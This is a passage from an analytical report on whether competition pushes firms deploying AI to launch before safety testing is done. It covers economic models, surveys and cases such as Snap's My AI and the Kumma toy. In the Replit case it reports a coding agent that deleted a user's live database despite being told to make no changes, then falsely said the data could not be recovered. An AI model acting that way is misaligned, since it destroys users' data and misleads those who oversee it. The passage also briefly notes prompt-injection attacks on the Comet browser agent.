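The model also assumes that safety work costs money but takes no time, so a firm can collect as many examples as it likes without a rival launching first. It therefore can't rule out the races that Choi and colleagues describe. A software firm could spend generously on safety in any given month and still launch three months too early.

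### When a bad reputation costs enough

This argument depends on b, the accident cost that the firm can avoid, which Tsoy assumes rather than measures. If that cost comes mainly from lost reputation, the argument holds only if customers notice the accident, blame the right company and can switch to another, and if the firm cares whether they come back.

Customers notice many accidents. In an October 2026 study by BSI, the British standards body, three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). Customers will also usually blame the deploying firm, since its name is on the chat window, even if the fault lies in the provider's model. This strengthens the argument that competition makes deploying firms more careful, because the blame falls on the company that can change the instructions and permissions.

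Other accidents stay hidden. A job applicant whom a CV sorter wrongly rejects will rarely find out why, and a traveller doesn't know about the cheaper fare that an assistant failed to show. The firm may not know about these errors either. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of IT professionals can't measure the quality of their agents' output. Fewer than half of the businesses in the BSI study had a formal process for managing incidents.

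If only one avoidable accident in four harms the firm, b falls to a quarter of its full value. With β = 1, this halves the safety target and doubles avoidable accidents per sale. An agency also has less reason to prevent accidents if customers who have had a bad experience with its assistant stop trusting all such assistants, because its rivals then bear part of the loss.

*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Ford gave quality checks to automated systems and let experienced engineers go, then put 350 of them back on quality work in June 2026. Ford couldn't overlook the cost of faulty cars, because they come back to the dealer with its badge on them and it pays for the repairs under warranty. Few chat assistants come with a warranty, and an agency may never hear about most of the bad answers its assistant gives.

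### A small firm with a short horizon

Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that no firm drives another out, and that accidents are ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. These assumptions are acceptable for a group of large banks, but most of them fail for a start-up with nine months of cash left, and so does the assumption that accidents are costly.

A firm's size matters because a set of tests costs about the same whether it protects ten thousand conversations or ten million. In Tsoy's extension to unequal firms, A is proportional to a firm's own sales, so with β = 1 a firm with a quarter of its rival's sales has a safety target half as high. The smaller firm probably also pays more per example, since it has fewer conversations to draw on and may have to hire a consultant to collect examples.

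A short horizon further weakens a firm's incentive to be careful. The model has a single round of sales, and all the accident costs arrive within it. But a start-up may have closed, or its founders may have sold it, before a customer discovers that the assistant gave wrong advice about travel insurance. Suppose the start-up has a quarter of its rival's sales, half of its accident costs would arrive after it has gone, and customers trace only half of the rest to it. Its A and b are then each a quarter of the rival's, and so is its target. If the rival aims for 2,000 examples, the start-up aims for 500. In the earlier example the provider had already supplied the equivalent of 1,000, so the start-up adds nothing.

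The model also assumes that the savings from AI and the penalty for accidents are both small compared with a firm's margins. This may not hold for a start-up, which can fail because a rival's product is cheaper or because of one bad accident. Tsoy sketches what happens if firms can push each other out of the market. Some may invest just enough to remove a competitor, and a firm that leaves invests nothing. Fear of closing could make a founder very careful, but a founder who expects to run out of money soon has little to lose from an accident that happens after that.

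Tsoy's model fits catastrophes worst. Its formula describes errors that become steadily rarer as a firm adds examples, such as rude replies and bad advice. A leak of every customer's passport scan may happen only once, and the firm may have no example that prepares it for one. If the start-up owns £200,000, it can lose no more than that, whether its customers lose £1 million or £50 million. Reputation gives it no more reason to prevent the larger loss than the smaller one, because either would put it out of business.

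### Firms that have pulled back

Some firms have recently become more careful with agents. The technology news site VentureBeat asks companies whether they let agents' changes go live after automated tests, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

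The samples are small. VentureBeat had 108 respondents in July and 140 in August, but 16% of the August group had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. If these were random samples, the 19-point fall would have a margin of error of 12 or 13 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

But the July and August surveys drew separate groups of volunteers, and the mix changed. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on buying AI, up from 44% in July. Among those with the final say, the share still fell from 88% to 61%, so seniority doesn't explain the drop. The groups may have differed in other ways. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, which would be a very surprising change for one set of companies in a month.

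An earlier survey makes the fall somewhat more believable. In June, 66% of 157 organisations allowed such changes or were preparing to, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). That figure seems to include organisations without agents. August's figure, calculated the same way, is 47%, so the fall doesn't depend on July being an unusual month. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, which covers the June results, advises readers to treat them as "directional, not precise", which seems right for all three surveys. VentureBeat calls the organisations it surveyed enterprises, which usually means larger companies, so the results are probably weak evidence about small fast followers.

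It is harder to say why companies pulled back. Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish a cause, and it didn't measure competition. If reputation were the reason, companies whose agents had failed in front of customers should have become more careful first. But VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that in July these companies were moving faster towards autonomy, although they trusted automated tests less than others did. The headline of Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the share removing human review as 85%. This may be partly because companies that hand more work to agents also see more of them fail, but it still fits poorly with the idea that accidents make companies more careful.

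In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test before release said an AI feature had passed the tests and then failed customers within the past year. The July figure was 49%, but it may include companies that don't test. If failures did become more common, or more people heard about them, the fall in August could be a delayed reaction.

Other reports describe companies that restricted their agents from the start. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a study of 500 large companies by Infosys, an IT services firm, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The study attributes this caution to gaps in governance, data access and accountability. It doesn't list competition as a reason, so many of these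 companies may not have been ready to do more.

*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives two examples. At Duke Energy, an American electricity company, agents coordinate simulations for planning the grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. Both companies are also large and expect to be around for decades, so they are the kind of firm Tsoy's model describes best.

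A survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, suggests that human checks are common more widely. It found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that 13% of organisations rely only on fully autonomous agents. Many executives expect these checks to loosen. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, under human oversight.

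Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprises in a global survey had withdrawn a customer-facing AI agent after launching it. These companies evidently found the agent's faults or costs serious enough to act on, which is consistent with the view that firms correct themselves. But customers had already been using the agents, and longer testing might have revealed the same faults before launch.

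## What rushed launches show

A count of withdrawn agents can't show why companies launched them when they did. Researchers can learn more from individual cases if they ask the same three questions about each: whether a rival's launch, or the fear of one, set the date; whether the company skipped a check it knew about; and whether a safety engineer would have caught the fault.

A failed launch supports the race argument only if the company skipped a check with a rival in mind. If it had no rival in mind, it was careless for some other reason, and it may have made an ordinary mistake if it skipped nothing. Hiring an engineer helps only if the engineer could have found the fault and somebody would have acted on the finding.

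### Snap's My AI

Snap runs Snapchat, a messaging app with a young audience. My AI is a chatbot inside the app that uses OpenAI's GPT models, so Snap is a deploying firm. *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which concluded an investigation by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the clearest account of how My AI works. When a user writes to My AI, Snap sends OpenAI the message, some earlier messages, whether the user is aged 13 to 17, the user's city if they share it, and Snap's own rules for replying. OpenAI's model writes an answer. Snap checks the answer against a list of terms and shows an error message if it finds a match. Snap described the system this way in the second half of 2023, and the guardrails may have been weaker at launch.

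The main events came quickly:

- **January 2023:** Snap begins to consider a generative AI feature.
- **22 to 24 February:** Snap holds a series of meetings on My AI's risks and writes its first data protection assessment.
- **27 February:** Snap launches My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid service.
- **14 March:** The Washington Post publishes the results of tests in which My AI gave harmful advice to accounts posing as teenagers.
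- **19 April:** Snap opens My AI to all users.
- **6 October:** The ICO provisionally finds that Snap broke data protection law.
- **22 November:** Snap submits a fifth assessment.
- **21 May 2024:** The ICO closes the case without an order.

Snap therefore went from first idea to paying customers in less than two months, and to everyone else seven weeks later.

It's harder to say that a rival made Snap hurry. Fortune (2023) described fierce competition over chatbots between Microsoft and Google when My AI launched. But according to a report carried by techyes, Google and Meta had so far held back products that would compete with My AI. Jones (2023) reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was still only planning its chatbots that August. Snap was therefore ahead of other social networks.

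That doesn't rule out competition as a motive. Jones recalls that Meta had already copied Snapchat's Stories and then its filters, so Snap had good reason to expect any head start to be short and to take one while it could. According to the techyes report, Snap's business was also struggling, and My AI would probably bring in paying subscribers. Fortune (2023) reported that Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, later said Snap could be one of the best ways to communicate with AI, if not the best. Snap had less to lose than Google, and its launch looks more like a bid for first-mover advantage than a panicked response to another company's launch. Snap announced the wider release in April around its own partner summit, and may have chosen the date simply to have something to announce there.

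### What Snap checked

UK law requires a company to assess the risks to people's data before it starts any processing that is likely to be high-risk. Snap dated its first assessment of its chatbot on the Friday before a Monday launch. The ICO's provisional view was that this version and the next three fell short. It thought Snap had not properly considered how generative AI changed the personal data it handled, or the risks of aiming marketing at 13- to 17-year-olds. It also thought Snap had not explained why it removed an in-app warning against sharing sensitive information with the chatbot.

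The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had a proper assessment. Snap then wrote the fifth version of its assessment, which was far more detailed, and the ICO accepted it. By that time, My AI had been running for almost nine months.

The ICO's decision was narrow. It judged Snap's assessment of what happens to personal data and did not rule on the advice that the chatbot gave to children. Its finding that Snap complied as of November 2023 also does not establish that Snap complied in February.

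Most of the evidence about how Snap tested My AI's answers comes from lawsuits. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*, filed in June 2025, alleges that Snap tested My AI for an unusually short time and didn't tell users. West Virginia made a similar claim when it sued in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state also alleges that Snap described the subscriber release as a way to "test new features at scale".

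If that is right, the subscribers were a large part of the test, and many of them were children. According to the ICO, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK between 1 March and 18 April 2023 were aged 13 to 17. Once everybody had access, that age group made up about 13% of April's monthly UK users. Children were therefore a larger share of users when there was the least experience with the product.

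A safety engineer would almost certainly have caught the fault, because anyone testing an app with so many teenage users would start by posing as a teenager. The Post's tests needed only accounts with a teenager's age on them. My AI told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. Fast Company Middle East describes another test, by a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the effects of technology. In that test, My AI advised a supposed 13-year-old about having sex with a 31-year-old.

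The fault is harder to fix than to find. Utah's investigators say that in their own tests, My AI kept chatting with an account whose user had claimed to be eight, and it advised a supposed 15-year-old on how to flirt with a teacher. The state chose to report these tests because they went badly, and it doesn't give a failure rate, but the results suggest that more than two years of patches hadn't solved the problem. A list of forbidden terms is of limited use in such conversations because a harmful suggestion can use ordinary words.

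### Why warnings did not stop the launch

At the end of July 2025, most of the blacked-out passages in Utah's complaint against Snap became public. According to the state's press release, published by Utah Policy as *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*, senior engineering managers at Snap had called the chatbot's rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees had also warned that the chatbot "hallucinates answers" and "can be tricked into saying just about anything". News From The States reports that the complaint includes the internal communications behind the "reckless" claim.

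These are still allegations, and a plaintiff selected the quotations. The press release leaves out how many managers there were, how their colleagues replied, and whether anyone proposed a later date. But if Utah's account is broadly right, Snap launched even though it had people who could see the problem.

One reason may be that Snap could go ahead without denying the risk. On the day of the launch, it told the public that My AI "can be tricked into saying just about anything", the exact words that Utah attributes to Snap's employees, and added "sorry in advance!" Snap passed the warning on as a disclaimer to My AI's users, many of whom were 15.

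Snap's formal risk process doesn't seem to have slowed the launch either. In each of the first four assessments, Snap rated harm to 13- to 17-year-olds as probable and significant, put the remaining risk at "high" even after its safeguards, and marked that risk as accepted. Under UK law, a high remaining risk would have required Snap to consult the ICO before starting. Snap told the ICO that the "high" rating was a clerical error. A senior executive said in a signed statement that the February meetings had settled on "medium", and that nobody on the team noticed the mistake as they copied it from version to version.

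The ICO accepted this, though it noted inconsistencies in Snap's account and found it odd that a rigorous process had repeated such an important error four times. Either the rating was right and Snap launched after recording a high risk to teenagers, or it was wrong and nobody read the assessment closely enough over three months to spot its worst entry. In both cases, the assessment did not decide whether My AI went ahead.

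The release to subscribers probably weakened the objectors' case too. "We haven't tested this enough" is a strong argument against a full launch, but a manager can answer it by proposing a limited launch as the test. This becomes a problem when the limited launch gives a bad result. The Post published its findings on 14 March. Snap revised its assessment on 13 April and may also have improved the chatbot, but it still opened My AI to everyone only 36 days after the findings were published.

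Users did not obviously punish Snap either. Utah cites an estimate from 2023 that 150 million people had sent My AI nearly 10 billion messages, and in September of that year Microsoft began supplying advertisements for its replies. This counts against the argument that reputation makes firms careful, because the failures were public and carried Snap's name, yet a very large number of people used the product. The launch was not a commercial disaster, though heavy use doesn't necessarily mean that users approved of My AI, since it sits at the top of every user's chat list.

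### Where the claims against Snap stand

Snap calls Utah's allegations about My AI misleading. In a statement quoted by Mortensen for KOAL News, the company said it had added safety and privacy protections since April 2023 and regularly monitors and evaluates the chatbot. It also accused the state of using the lawsuit to impose age checks that a court had already blocked.

Snap then sued Utah in federal court to stop the state from using its consumer-protection law in this way. In March 2026 the judge declined to hear the case because it might interfere with the one in state court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). The ruling left Utah's claims about My AI undecided. West Virginia's suit is only a month old and, according to Bot Mutiny, mostly concerns parts of Snapchat other than My AI. McElhinny's *West Virginia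 attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths* (2026) treats it mainly as a case about sexual extortion.

A federal complaint about Snap's My AI has an even less certain status. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, announced that it had referred the complaint, which concerned risks to young users, to the Department of Justice. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says the agency had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to, but gives none of the evidence. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) calls the meeting that approved the referral "farcical". Ferguson did not take part in the meeting. Snap replied that the complaint contained inaccuracies, lacked concrete evidence and identified no tangible harm, according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s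 AI Chatbot to Justice Department*.

After nearly four years, one regulator has closed its case and no court has decided whether Snap tested My AI properly. A founder or product manager can therefore wait years for the consequences of a launch date.

### Kumma, the talking bear

FoloToy, a much smaller company than Snap, sells Kumma, a teddy bear that talks with children through a rented model, originally one of OpenAI's. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG published tests in which Kumma talked about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches.

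Over the next few weeks, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models for breaking its rules, and FoloToy took the bear off sale and promised a safety review. In the same period, Kumma returned to the market on a platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and OpenAI then restored FoloToy's access.

There is no good public evidence that a rival's launch determined when Kumma first went on sale. The speed of its return is more suggestive, because a toy company with nothing to sell in late November misses holiday sales. But a company with no competitors would also want its toy in shops before Christmas, so the quick return could reflect commercial pressure rather than competitive pressure.

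FoloToy hasn't shown in any detail what it did before the first launch, so it is unclear whether the company skipped a check. A safety engineer would very probably have found the problem. PIRG's testers found it by talking to the bear, and they noticed that its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. A dozen short questions might have missed that, so it helped to know that children talk to toys for a long time.

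Kumma needed all its tests again because the platform had changed. FoloToy's case also shows that a deploying firm can replace a provider that cuts it off, at least if the firm's product needs little more than conversation.

### A coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Replit rents models from providers such as Anthropic. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes. It still deleted his live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies, and then wrongly reported that he couldn't get the data back.

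An instruction like Lemkin's only makes a model less likely to do something. If the agent's login doesn't have permission to delete the live database, the agent can't delete it, however the model interprets a request to stop. Programmers have kept test data apart from live data for decades because people also delete the wrong thing. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, and Replit quickly began to separate test and live data automatically. It also worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

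The known check here was separating the databases, and Replit's fast repair suggests that this didn't take much work. A safety engineer or most database administrators would have asked for it. The link to competition is weaker. Several companies were selling coding agents that summer and adding features quickly, so one would expect a race. But nothing public shows that Replit considered separating the databases earlier and put it off because of a rival. It may just not have expected its customers to run an agent on live data.

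### Thirty agents compared

These cases are well known because they went wrong. Launches that a company delays and then completes without trouble rarely make the news. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose products without regard to whether they had failed. They selected 30 agents that were widely used or came from prominent companies, and that customers could use without engineering skills. For each agent, they looked for public information in 45 fields, eight of which concerned safety, with a cut-off at the end of 2025.

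The Index found no information for 135 of its 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 fields. The companies publish a good deal about their agents but much less about how safe those agents are. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability test scores, often without safety results.

The gaps vary by type of product:

| Type of agent | Products | Safety fields with no public information |
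|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

These types don't exactly match the division between model providers and deploying firms. Most of the business platforms come from companies that rent their main models, but the group also includes products from Google and OpenAI. The division is clearer in safety testing. Only four products have a safety evaluation specific to the agent rather than the model inside it, and all four come from model providers: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The three products with documented testing by outsiders, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, also come from model providers.

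That result is striking because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, dangerous behaviour in an agent arises from its planning, tools and memory as well as from the model. OpenAI can test ChatGPT Agent from the model up to the final product, but most of the others can't test their agents this way.

Companies that train their own models can also disclose little about safety. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trains its own models, published information in one of eight safety fields, as did Manus, which builds on other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight.

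HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, offers Breeze agents that run only on OpenAI's models. It holds certificates for data security and privacy and says an outside firm tried to break into the system, but it doesn't publish the methods or results. Customers set up the agents by filling in templates. By default, an agent needs a person's approval before it acts, but one that starts automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent in the middle of a task. HubSpot can't foresee how every customer will use its agents, and its customers, like the travel agency, can't inspect the model.

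Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, carries more obvious risks. Once a user gives the agent a task, it proceeds without further approval. In 2025 security researchers found several ways to attack it by prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, no outside testing, and no measures to contain the agent if those defences failed.

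Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had published and didn't test the agents, so an empty field doesn't show that a company skipped a test. A company may test thoroughly and keep the results from its competitors or from plaintiffs' lawyers. The researchers gave all the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 cases drew substantive comments, so most companies passed up an easy chance to fill the gaps. They may have had nothing to add, or the people responsible may not have read the email.

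Publishing safety work does not prove that a product is safe. Eight of the 30 products had known security incidents or reported concerns, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and Gemini Enterprise, whose providers publish the most safety work. Researchers examine well-known products most closely, which may partly explain this.

The sample also rarely includes start-ups with only nine months of cash, the firms that matter most here, because a product could qualify through a developer worth at least $1 billion, heavy search traffic, or membership of certain industry groups. If large software companies leave two thirds of their safety fields blank, small fast followers seem unlikely to do better, but this can't be confirmed from the Index.

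Almost all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and outside China only the companies that train those models don't rent them. Rivals therefore share some faults, and in Choi and colleagues' model, shared faults make rivals hurry more. Nine of the products let customers choose among providers, which should reduce the overlap a little.

### What would separate haste from error

Surveys cover more companies than the Index, but the failure rates that BSI and VentureBeat reported don't show whether the companies had rushed. Questions about agents "going rogue" are also vague, since a respondent could count anything from a deleted database to an email with the wrong discount. The firms that pay for such surveys often sell products meant to fix the problems they cover.

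Trend Micro asked decision makers whether they had overridden security concerns to keep up, but not what happened as a result. The failure surveys cover results but don't show whether the companies had overridden such concerns. Asking the same companies both questions would take very little effort and would be an improvement.

A proper answer needs records of individual launches, good and bad. For each one, researchers would want to know:

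- the date the firm had planned before its rival moved, and the date it actually launched
- which tests it had planned, which it finished, and who decided to drop the rest
- the serious faults that appeared in the first six months, with the number of users
- whether one of the dropped tests would have found each fault

The last item matters most. Suppose some firms bring a launch forward after a rival's announcement and others keep to their plans. If haste causes the faults, the hurried launches should have more of the faults that a dropped test would have found, but about the same number of faults that nobody had thought to test for. If ordinary error causes them, each kind should be about as common in one group as in the other. Firms that hurry because they are badly run would confuse the comparison, since they might have more of both kinds of fault.

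New model releases can help researchers separate the effects of competition from those of difficult technology. A provider releases a model to all its customers at about the same time, whether or not they have close competitors. Researchers could compare a software firm with five rivals to a regional water company that uses the same model for its help desk and whose customers can't switch. If the software firm drops more tests after a release than before, and the water company doesn't, competition becomes a much better explanation than the difficulty of the technology.

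Showing that rushed launches have more avoidable faults would take more cases than anyone has publicly collected. If 30% of rushed launches had a fault that testing would have caught, compared with 15% of other launches, researchers would need about 120 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. My AI, Kumma and Replit are only three cases, and they drew attention because they failed.

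The records exist in launch calendars, test logs and messages between managers. Companies rarely publish them, and Utah obtained internal information from Snap only by subpoena. Lawsuits will continue to produce such documents, but from launches that hurt somebody, so the sample will leave out companies that delayed their launches.

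## Whether deploying firms need, and can hire, their own safety engineers

According to Utah's complaint, Snap launched its chatbot, My AI, even though some of its engineers thought it wasn't ready. Snap may have needed someone with the power to delay a launch. FoloToy hasn't shown that anyone at the company talked to its toy bear, Kumma, for as long as PIRG's testers did. It may have needed someone to spend an afternoon testing the toy.

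People who work on AI safety disagree about whether deploying firms should compete for safety specialists. Some want every organisation that uses AI to have someone responsible for AI safety. Others think there are too few specialists for that, and that nearly all of them do more good at the companies that train the models.

### The case for safety staff wherever firms use AI

Supporters of spreading specialists out say that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on how its maker built it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has long argued that complex systems can fail even when every part works as designed, because nobody controlled how the parts would interact. In the booking example, the model could interpret a refund request correctly and the refund tool pay out correctly, but the money might go to the wrong person because two customers share an email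 address in the agency's records. Only someone who can see the model's reply, the tool and the records together is likely to find the problem.

Safeguards can also weaken after launch. The researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how organisations under pressure to save money and effort move gradually towards unsafe practice without anyone deciding to. An agency whose staff approve every refund above £200 might raise the limit to £400 in a busy August and never lower it. The provider can't see this happen, and the software firm has little reason to look. Competition could cause this slow decline just as it can cause an early launch, but neither Choi and colleagues' model nor Tsoy's includes it.

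Supporters also point to older industries. Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft, but airlines employ their own safety staff. Hospitals report faults in the devices they buy, and banks must check models that they didn't build. Most supporters would require more of firms whose systems affect more people. A small system might need only someone who is responsible for it part-time and has the authority to switch it off, while one that reaches millions might need a separate team to check the builders' work.

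The comparison with airlines has limits. Airlines employ safety staff largely because the law requires it, and most are big enough to afford them. A travel agency is much closer in size to a café, which can take card payments without employing anyone who understands encryption because payment companies built most of the security into the card reader. But a card reader does the same job in every café, whereas an AI model's correct answer to a question about refunds depends on the refund policy of the company using it.

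### The case for keeping specialists at model providers

A specialist at a provider can improve a product that thousands of firms use. Suppose 10,000 firms build on the same model and each has 100 faulty conversations a month. The model causes 20 of these, and the firm's own instructions, data or tools cause the other 80. A specialist at the provider who halves the model's faults prevents 100,000 faulty conversations a month, while a specialist at one of the firms who halves that firm's own faults prevents 40.

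On these invented numbers, one more specialist would do more good at the provider than at a deploying firm, unless the firm is very large. A bank with a thousand times as many conversations would gain 40,000 a month from its own specialist, which is at least comparable to the gain from placing one at the provider.

But the specialist at the provider can do nothing about the other 800,000 faulty conversations, and hiring a hundred more would not change that. So it can be true that the next specialist should go to a provider even though most of the faults need somebody at the deploying firms. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two claims as incompatible.

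The case for leaving safety to providers rather than deploying firms is strongest for catastrophic misuse. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, a travel agency that deploys it can't be the safeguard, because a weapon-maker it blocked would use another firm's product. The provider has to test for that ability and block it before release.

The two sides also disagree about what follows if AI becomes far more powerful within a few years. Those who favour providers say that a few companies will then make the decisive choices, so specialists should work there. Their opponents reply that deploying firms in a hurry will hand more control to AI before they have learned to supervise it. Both could well happen. Someone worried about losing control of the most advanced models will care more about what happens at the providers, while someone worried about refunds, loans and medical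 appointments will care more about the deploying firms.

### Skills that need the model and skills that need the workplace

The disagreement shrinks further once the work is divided by what a person must have access to:

| Work | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Studying the computations inside a model | The model's parameters and a lot of computing power |
| Training a model to refuse or to follow instructions reliably | Control of the training process |
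| Spotting an attack that spreads across many customers | Traffic from all of them |
| Testing an assistant with its real tools and data | The firm's systems, terms and typical customers |
| Deciding what an agent may do without approval | Authority over the firm's own software and money |
| Investigating a complaint | Logs, and somebody who knows what the right answer was |

The first three mostly belong at providers, though outsiders can study the internals of open models. The last three belong at deploying firms or the software firms that supply them.

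MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety staff at the providers also fall into two groups. Some research new safety methods, and others build those methods into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The interviewees said nobody can study the second kind of work outside a leading AI company, and it requires senior software engineering skills gained over years in industry.

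A travel software firm needs a different kind of safety engineer, one who can write tests, read logs, restrict a login and think like a dishonest customer. A good software tester or security engineer can probably learn the rest, including how models fail, and doesn't need to have published research on the inside of neural networks. If that is right, deploying firms compete with providers for capable engineers, as other employers do, but rarely for the few people who can do the most specialised safety research.

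### What one specialist costs a small firm

Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, payroll taxes and software. The cost doesn't depend much on how many customers the firm has, so it weighs far more on a small firm:

| Firm's yearly revenue | Full-time specialist | One day a week at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 3.75% of revenue | 0.75% |
| $80 million | 0.375% | 0.075% |
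| $800 million | 0.0375% | 0.0075% |

For many small firms, 3.75% of revenue is a large part of the year's profit, while the biggest firm in the table might spend more than the same amount on a conference.

A specialist is worth hiring if the accidents they prevent would cost the firm more than the specialist does. If AI accidents cost each firm 2.5% of its revenue and a specialist can prevent half of them, the $8 million firm would pay $300,000 to save $100,000, so it doesn't hire. The $800 million firm would save $10 million. It would surely need more than one specialist to do that, but it could employ 20 for $6 million and still be $4 million better off. A single specialist breaks even at a firm with $24 million in revenue.

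The firm's calculation leaves out its customers' losses. If the small firm's accidents also cost customers $600,000 that the firm never has to repay, the specialist prevents $400,000 of harm in total. Hiring one would benefit the firm and its customers combined, but the firm itself would still lose $200,000 a year.

Competition can make this worse. In the comparison drawn from Tsoy's model, moving from two firms to five with more similar products cut each firm's sales by about half and also lowered prices. A firm that had $8 million in revenue would have less than $4 million, and the same specialist would cost more than 7.5% of that. This effect is separate from the race to launch and would occur even if every firm were willing to wait.

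Small firms can reduce the cost by sharing a specialist. A software firm that supplies two hundred travel agencies can employ one for $1,500 per agency per year, less than any agency would pay to hire its own. The specialist would still need someone at each agency who knows its terms, sees its complaints and can switch the assistant off, but this could be a manager with clear instructions and an hour a week. So it seems reasonable to expect every firm to have a responsible person, but too much to expect each to have a safety engineer.

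### Who does this work now

Official statistics don't show how many AI safety engineers there are or what they earn, because the US government's occupational classification has no entry for people who test and limit AI systems. It does have entries for information security analysts and software testers. Its "health and safety engineers" deal with machinery, chemicals and buildings.

Most of the available data instead concern AI governance, the policies, approvals and checks that control how an organisation uses AI. An AI governance manager might write the rule that a person must approve large refunds, while a safety engineer makes the software enforce that rule and then tries to get round it. Some people do both jobs, but many governance staff couldn't do the engineering.

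The IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy specialists, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. In its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance, as did close to 90% of those at organisations already using AI. These figures are probably too high for businesses in general, because a firm with nobody working on privacy or governance is unlikely to have received the survey.

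Large organisations were much more likely than small ones to be working on AI governance. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees made up 5% of those working on it and 20% of those that weren't. Together with the 77% figure, this implies that a little under half of these small organisations were working on it, compared with over 90% of those with more than 80,000 employees.

Legal and privacy departments often lead AI governance. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) report that privacy had primary responsibility for it in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17%, ethics and compliance in 6%, and security in 5%. Large companies can divide the work among several people, while smaller ones look for one person who understands AI, risk and compliance and can turn legislation into workable policy. Such a person would be hard to find at the salary a small firm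 is likely to offer.

Many privacy staff handle AI governance on top of their existing jobs. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80% of respondents had taken on extra duties, and 68% of those respondents, or about 54% of everyone surveyed, had taken on AI governance.

Meanwhile, the teams given these duties may be shrinking. A survey by ISACA (2026), an association for IT security, audit and privacy professionals, found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Of the more than 1,800 respondents, 47% said their technical privacy roles were understaffed, compared with 37% for legal and compliance roles. Half expected their budget to fall within a year.

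ISACA's figures on privacy teams are only indirect evidence about AI safety. If firms give AI governance to privacy teams and those teams shrink, fewer people are doing more work. But a privacy team may have shrunk because the firm moved some of its staff to a new AI team, and the figures would not distinguish the two cases. The median team size could also fall because more small organisations answered the survey, even if no team shrank.

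The IAPP's staffing figures are more than two and a half years old, and there appears to be no 2026 edition. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) draws on a newer survey of more than 600 people, taken between April and June 2025, but concentrates on how organisations structure their governance. The profession is also still defining its jobs. At the end of September 2026, Casovan introduced a set of standard roles in *AI Governance Skills Framework* and asked whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager.

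### What employers advertise and pay

Job advertisements are more recent than the staffing survey and show what employers ask for. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) covers 1,143 American advertisements for privacy jobs, collected between June and August 2025. Of these, 51% mentioned AI, but only 68 (6%) had "AI" in the job title. Employers often added AI to an existing role, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance".

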